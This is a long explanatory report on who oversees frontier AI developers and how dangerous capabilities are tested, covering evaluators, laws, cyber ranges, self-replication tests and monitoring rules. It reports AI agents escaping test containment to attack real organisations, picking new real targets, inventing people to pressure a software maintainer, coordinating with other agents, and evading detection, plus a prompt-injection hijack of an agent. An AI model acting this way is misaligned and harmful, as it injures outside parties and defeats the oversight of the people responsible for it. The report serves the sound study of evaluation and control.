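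The committee's sources of information look weaker than its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff for this work. Fortune reported that Kolter may attend the company's board meetings and see what that board learns about AI safety decisions, but this helps only if managers report problems to the board. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and advised that they did not need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The attack also came from models in testing, whereas the delays Kolter described concerned models awaiting release.

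The committee's independence is also limited. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The other two are Kolter and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a majority of its directors. They cannot block a model themselves. If they thought a release too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or appoint new ones, and the model might be released before they succeeded. The trust is therefore badly suited to an emergency, though it can influence the company's course over several years. A large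 enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

### Private evaluators under contract

Private evaluators have the technical staff that part-time directors lack. METR measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks and investigates misbehaviour, and Apollo Research, a British organisation, specialises in studying whether models deceive the people who control them. A private evaluator has no legal right to see what a developer keeps secret, so its contract with the developer largely determines what it can learn and what it can tell the public.

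When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI supplied the finished model and a version without its usual guardrails. METR also saw the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the results, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can reveal how a company uses a model and which faults it already knows about, which testing the model alone might not.

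A developer can also limit an evaluator by choosing what the evaluator examines. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. If a company makes no claim about a danger, an assessment built around its claims may miss it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more demanding system, in which private auditors with deep access to secret information would check developers' safety and security claims. They would also judge each company against outside standards and examine the whole organisation, including who makes safety decisions, how well it guards its models and how it uses unreleased ones. Testing products is not enough, because a model that never goes on sale can still do harm. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI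 policy researcher, runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of this kind but does not aim to be the main auditor.

Because audits differ in how much they prove, the proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more secret information, relies less on what the company says and covers risks across the company. The leading developers should reach it soon.
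- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take still less on trust. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

A company can still hide something important from even the best audits today. This matters for existential risk because a developer would have a strong motive to hide that it had built a system it could not control, or that it wanted to use its system to gain power.

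Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse if they change. For instance, an auditor might find an agent safe because it has no internet access. If the developer connected it to the internet a week later, the finding would no longer apply.

Private auditors cannot block a release, but other institutions could give companies financial reasons to do well in audits. Governments could buy AI only from audited companies and require those companies to carry insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to study the audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Government would approve the non-profit's standards, so this largely private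 system would still need public authority. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other possible auditors contributed to the proposal and might gain work from it. That is a reason to test its benefits in pilots before making it compulsory.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators would work in the company on these terms and could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

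The companies were less generous in negotiations. As recently as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The conflict is hard to resolve because details of how a company trained a model may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of what could go wrong.

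#### Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. The staff still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

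METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for that work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out.

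Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared METR's access to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners represent a public authority that can demand records and punish the bank. METR's access depends on an agreement that Anthropic chose to make and need not renew.

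#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to examine claims about, for example, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect models that did so. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards successful actions. Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. All four jobs could produce useful findings, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

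The assessors have much narrower access than employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two appear able to talk to employees, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz reported that Apollo may not publish what it learns from such talks unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

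These rules would work well enough for a fault that leaves traces in data, but badly for one that only a worried engineer knows about, because the engineer could not report it without the company knowing. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, the remaining staff may now be more hesitant to talk.

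OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. The agreements are therefore a reasonable start for a pilot, but they don't meet Altman's promise. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer to meeting Amodei's.

### State laboratories

A state laboratory answers to ministers rather than to the companies it tests, and its staff can use classified information about weapons and hostile states. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. If each technical employee cost $300,000 a year, including equipment and computing, the $10 million budget of the American centre, CAISI, would pay for about 33.

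A small team can still find things that a company has missed. In 2025 the American centre attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that this attack succeeded about half the time and could let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI had invited the testing under a voluntary agreement and could have refused it.

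*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the British institute also issued technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models. The institute has no legal power to make developers follow the guidance. Companies may share more with a laboratory that cannot punish them for what it finds, but a company with something to hide can share less.

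Governments can sometimes supply the missing pressure informally. Techzine's *OpenAI postpones GPT-5.6 and IPO* reported that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and that officials then approved access customer by customer. This was quicker than passing a law. But officials can make such a request without a published standard, and the company has no formal decision to challenge in court. Officials could use the same pressure to punish a company because it had annoyed the president, or spare one because it had pleased him.

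### Bodies with legal force

#### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of any body described here. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

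Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

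The Act does not require a licence before release, so a dangerous model may reach the public before the Commission acts. Withdrawal also applies only within the EU, so a company could keep selling the model elsewhere or using it in its own research, where a system that improves other AI systems would mostly be used. The Commission's demands will still probably influence global practice, since few large companies want to lose the European market or build a separate model for it.

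#### New York and California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a detailed safety plan that covers how they use outside evaluators and control models used internally. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will collect incident reports and publish its own findings each year from 2028. Developers fund the office through compulsory fees, so its income does not depend on their goodwill.

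The office cannot block a model. Legislators had voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but removed the ban in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is about 40 minutes of revenue.

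The definition of an incident also matters. Developers must report within 72 hours if, for example, a loss of control causes death or injury, or if a model outside an evaluation uses deception to get around its developer's controls. A company could argue that it need not report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured no one and began during an evaluation.

California's SB 53 likewise requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than adopting a voluntary plan and being honest about it. Penalties could reach millions of dollars.

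A law of this kind can encourage companies to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and European rules. In its older policy, OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators, but in the new framework it says only that it "may" seek outside input, according to Not For Private Gain. The new framework also mostly excludes models used inside the company, which the older policy covers. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum standard, but they would again risk writing wrong guesses into law.

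Two other Californian bills dealt with the auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, who would then have gained some protection from lawsuits. That protection could attract companies to a voluntary system, but victims might be worse off with a lenient certifier than with none. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These measures would make bad auditors easier to identify, but they would not give auditors more access.

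#### The courts

California has also gone to court without relying on a special AI regulator. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

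A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff answer under oath, as Kolter's testimony about the two delays illustrates. If Bonta wins, the judge could also impose more specific changes than state law now requires. But lawsuits take years and usually begin after something has gone wrong, so they are useful mainly for dealing with failures that people survive.

### The White House Accord

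On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. These commitments resemble parts of what Brundage and colleagues want, but the accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court. The companies choose their own auditors and decide how much to show them.

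OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thought this plausible, and considered Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access much stronger. The accord requires so little detail that a few short pilots might satisfy it. The promise of a board committee changes little at OpenAI, which has had one since 2024. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also fits the accord's terms, but Amodei made the commitment behind it more than two weeks before the signing.

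The accord may still help make outside audits normal, and a company that drops its auditor will now have to explain why. Legislators could later require such audits by law. A fair test of the accord would be whether all six companies, not just the two that had already promised embedded evaluators, publish an auditor's name, the limits of its access and its findings.

### Proposals for Congress

The US Congress that takes office in January 2027 could give some of these bodies more power. Some legislators have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. Other bills would create a regulator that could block dangerous models.

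After the November elections, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, worked out how many Republican votes an AI bill would need. The Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join all the Democrats. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. At least 11 Republican senators would have to vote for the override, along with 40 Republican representatives if the Democrats hold exactly 250 seats. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but he expects an override to be very hard at the current level of concern.

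Congress has easier options. It could address the staff shortage at CAISI by adding money for the centre to a bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. It could also hold hearings and ask company staff under oath what they are training and which safety tests they never published, which could reveal some of what companies keep secret. Neither step would give the centre a right to see new models. For that, Congress would have to turn the voluntary testing agreements into a legal duty. This would be a smaller change than creating a regulator that can block releases, and easier to reverse if the tests proved useless.

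### An agency on the model of the IAEA

No national body can inspect a developer in a country that refuses to cooperate. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two other OpenAI co-founders, proposes an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would cover projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. Its staff could inspect systems, restrict how widely developers deploy them, and require audits.

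The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material, install cameras and compare what they find with official records. They cannot stop a government from diverting material, but the agency's board can report violations to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

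The IAEA's history shows that an inspectorate can give warning and make cheating harder, but its member governments still have to act on the warning. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the sites it had declared. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places in the countries that accept it. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

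AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear programs in one respect, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in secret, whereas producing bomb-grade uranium takes large industrial plants. Inspectors could still count the chips developers use for training and monitor how much electricity they draw. But knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are computing, and better algorithms may let a dangerous project use fewer of them. An agency of this kind would work best if a few countries continued to control the supply of advanced chips, and if the United States and China both wanted it to succeed. Without them, it could set common standards for tests but not enforce a halt.

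### Dividing the work

Most of these bodies complement one another, so a government can use several. In *Public vs private bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues studied how nine industries and other fields divide audits between government and private firms. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Their reasons are that the potential harm is large, the information is sensitive, and checking a developer's claims is expensive. Private auditors under public supervision may be more efficient at tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and at audits of management and computer security, for which other fields already have established methods.

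Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of employees for this work. CAISSI could not do it at its present budget. METR's position inside Anthropic reverses Stein and colleagues' division of labour, since a private group is now doing some of the most sensitive work. This arrangement is sensible as a temporary measure while METR has access and expertise that governments lack, but METR cannot make Anthropic act on its findings.

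To reduce the danger of losing control of AI, the most valuable addition would be a legal right for state laboratories to examine the most capable models, including those that developers use only internally. The laboratories could report to a separate regulator with the power to order safeguards or a delay. This separation would let testers publish awkward results without having to defend a decision to hold back a product. Developers' internal committees would still be useful because they can act within hours, and private auditors could do routine checks. A country that doubts the size of the risk could adopt the right of access first and leave the power to delay releases for later.

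| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can stop | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | What managers and the company's board pass on | Safeguards and further information before a release | Releases | The board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | What the company shares | Nothing directly, but it chooses directors | Nothing directly | Its stated purpose, though a large majority of shareholders can change its rules |
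| Private evaluator under contract | What the contract allows | Nothing | Nothing | Its own leadership, within the contract |
| Embedded evaluator | At Anthropic, most of what risk staff see; at OpenAI, agreed material | Nothing | Nothing | Its own leadership, within the agreement |
| State laboratory (AISI, CAISSI) | Open-weight models and whatever developers share | Nothing | Nothing, though the government may ask for a delay | Ministers or the president |
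| EU AI Office | Documents, models and source code | Information, access and safeguards | Sale of a model in the EU | The Commission and the EU's courts |
| New York's new office | Safety plans, disclosures and incident reports | Reports and fees, with fines through the attorney general | Nothing | The state government |
| California's attorney general | Evidence that a court orders a company to produce | Changes that a court orders | Practices that a court forbids | Voters and the courts |
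| International agency (proposed) | Sites and systems that a treaty opens | Inspections and audits in member countries | Little, unless member countries act | Member countries |

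## Turning an existential threat into tests, and running them safely

No experiment can measure the chance of human extinction, so testers break the threat down into tasks that a model can attempt in hours or days. They describe a path to catastrophe, list the abilities it requires and build tasks that serve as proxies for those abilities. They then try to get the model's best performance on the tasks and compare it with what people can do. Each step leaves something out, so the final tasks can be very different from the original threat.

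### From a threat to a task

In one scenario, an AI system gets out of its developer's control, breaks into other organisations' networks and takes over computers there to run copies of itself. It then survives efforts by companies and governments to remove it, and uses its position to gain power that people can never take back. A system can follow this path only if it has every ability the path requires, and it may have some but not others. If it lacks one, it might still find another path, such as persuading an employee to let it in.

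Testers can check a model for specific hacking abilities, but not for "loss of control over humanity's future". To take over a company's network, for example, an intruder has to find out which machines it contains, exploit a weakness in one, steal login details and move from machine to machine, preferably unnoticed. OpenAI used similar reasoning to define the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

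Britain's AISI has long tested hacking skills one at a time with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Real attacks combine dozens of such steps. If a model had a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps and could not retry any, it would complete the attack only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would do so 72% of the time. Modest gains in separate skills can therefore produce a sudden jump in how often a model completes an attack. To measure complete attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into.

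A model's test results also depend on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most it can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up for one AISI range. The model gets standard software for testing network security and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A program condenses the earlier parts of a run so that the model can keep working. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the token limit. A fair comparison between models therefore needs equal token limits. AISI also found that raising the limit can change how fast frontier models appear to be improving.

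Testers also have to check how the model reached its answer, because an agent that finds the answer in a badly protected file has not shown that it can break into a network. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

Finally, testers compare the model with people, usually by estimating how long a skilled person would need for the same task. This gives a minister who knows nothing about hacking some idea of how hard the task is, and suggests whether the model adds much to what criminals can already do. The comparison is rough because experts differ in speed. It can also understate the danger, since an attacker might run hundreds of copies of a model that is no faster than a person.

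### AISI's cyber ranges

#### The Last Ones

"The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI laid out a 32-step route, which it estimates would take human experts about 20 hours, and grouped the steps into nine milestones to record partial progress.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed 6 of 10 runs in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Ten runs are too few to be sure that the newer version was better. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each run, a gap of three or more completed runs would appear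 in about a quarter of such comparisons.

Even the lower rate is worrying if an attacker can try repeatedly. At 30% per attempt, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, provided that the failures did not alert anyone. In this test range, failures could not alert anyone because the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

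A second range, "Cooling Tower", shows that a failure can be hard to interpret. It simulates a company with industrial control systems, and Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. But the model had got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed this range as well.

#### Zero Energy

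AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, helped review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and automated protection on its computers. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. It told the models to obtain a password record that would give them control of the research network, and gave them no hints. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

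AISI later reported that two models had solved its hardened cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* give the results.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
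| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw the two successful models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this range. If its true success rate were 78%, such a streak would happen only about one time in 20. The twelve successes are much weaker evidence that it could do the same on other networks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that results support predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but it is unclear how far an ability carries over to another setting.

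AISI listed many differences between Zero Energy and a real attack. It had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows security feature because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. Nobody watched the network or responded to the intrusion. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A mistake in the set-up also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login details.

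All of these made the attack easier or less realistic, but better agent software, a larger budget or a person steering the model might have improved the results. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help. Infosecurity Magazine reported that he also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

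An earlier private evaluation supports that caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in September tests. On tasks involving finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Evasion mattered little in Zero Energy because nobody was watching, but an AI system trying to escape human control would depend on it.

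Zero Energy therefore covers one part of the path described above. The models attacked because AISI told them to, so the result is not evidence that they would choose to attack on their own. They took over one small network, whereas a system trying to escape human control would need many, including some with the specialised chips that frontier models run on. It would also have to keep control of them while governments and companies worked together to remove it. What the range measures is much closer to a large criminal attack on hospitals or banks than to human extinction.

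### Biology, self-replication and AI research

Testing is harder when people have to do part of the work. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025 to find out whether AI helps them with biology. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. Both attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

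These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap. The trial could have missed a real effect, because the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it leaves open whether they helped a little, whether newer models help more, and how much such models would help a trained biologist.

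The trial is also far from a test of whether an attacker could cause an existential catastrophe, because an attacker would need more than laboratory skill. But it measured people's hands-on laboratory work, so it is more informative than a set of questions about biology.

AISI's self-replication tests deal more directly with loss of control. If a model can copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't know about, switching off the original will not stop it. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which divides this ability into obtaining resources, acquiring a model's weights, installing copies on other computers and keeping them running. Models at the time could do many of the separate tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

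In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60% of simplified self-replication tests, though AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. The tests cover a necessary step toward catastrophe, but self-replication alone would not cause one. The copies would also need computing power, which costs money and leaves traces in electricity use and cloud accounts, and they would have to be able to cause harm that people cannot undo.

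AISI also gives models simplified AI research tasks, which relate to recursive self-improvement. Whether models outperform people on this kind of work can depend on the time limit. In RE-Bench, a benchmark METR published in 2024, human experts and AI agents tackled the same seven research engineering problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours in total. Newer models are far more capable, but the time limit can still affect the comparison.

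Success in tests of AI research skill is the least directly tied to physical harm of these measures, since writing excellent training code hurts nobody by itself. It may still matter most for existential risk, because a model that speeds up AI research could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, though its test scores cannot show how much sooner.

### When a test causes harm

To measure dangerous abilities, testers run capable models with fewer safeguards than customers get. In July 2026, several of those models harmed or tried to harm people outside the tests.

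The worst case was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, and METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Sam Altman called it "the most severe event we've seen", according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A company can stop its agents only if it knows they have left the test, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

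Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests, The Indian Express reported, and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic and the partner that ran the test environment had misunderstood each other about whether the models had internet access. In one case, harmful code reached 15 computers, including one at a security firm. In another, a model failed to break into its assigned target, then looked for a different one and broke into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*. That is about one breach in every 47,000 runs, but a company that runs so many tests needs a far lower rate.

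OpenAI disclosed that a similar mistake in an outside test by Irregular let an OpenAI model attack a real website, which the model took for part of the simulation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems the company found to internet controls and says that the models mainly believed they were in simulations. Better containment would solve the problem of a model that follows its instructions but attacks a real website by mistake. A model that looks for a new target is exceeding its instructions, which is also evidence about its alignment.

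#### AISI's own incident

In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That changed in the last week of July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

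Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

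AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, had switched off filters against hacking, and had not told them what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. For these reasons, the rate of 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in ordinary use. But the runs do show that the model can deceive people in pursuit of a goal without being asked to.

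The institute's general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, about three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access, and admitted that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models became more capable.

### Pauses, repairs and voluntary rules

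AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring that can flag or block an agent during a run, and changed how it designs tests. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access and check that a task can be solved within the rules.

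CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the Zero Energy runs took place offline, with separate monitoring. A mistake by AISI let the models start too far inside the network, which made the result harder to interpret but put no outsider at risk because the range was offline. Testers will keep making such mistakes, so they need containment that still holds when one part of the set-up is wrong.

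Simulations can also replace some tests on the open internet. In September AISI recreated the conditions for a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people install. The test involved no real maintainers, and AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests briefly. Reuters reported that by 31 August the company had added safeguards and restarted the outside tests. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that a few of those training tasks stayed on hold until staff had reviewed them or improved the monitoring.

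AISI's riskiest tests were on hold when, on 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for hacking. Poor security at an evaluation body can therefore leave a country with less testing just when a more dangerous model arrives.

#### The ten practices

On 16 October the American centre, CAISSI, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. It wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. National Law Review sets them out in five stages.

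| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Get staff ready to respond. | Limit each agent to the access it needs, hold drills and assess the risk before each run. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Place decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits, and keep agents away from the logs. |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and study the evidence. 6. Stop the activity. | Keep the model's weights and records of what it tried, and pause similar agents. |
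| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. |
| Report | 8. Tell those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. | Warn organisations whose systems the agent used on the way to its target. |

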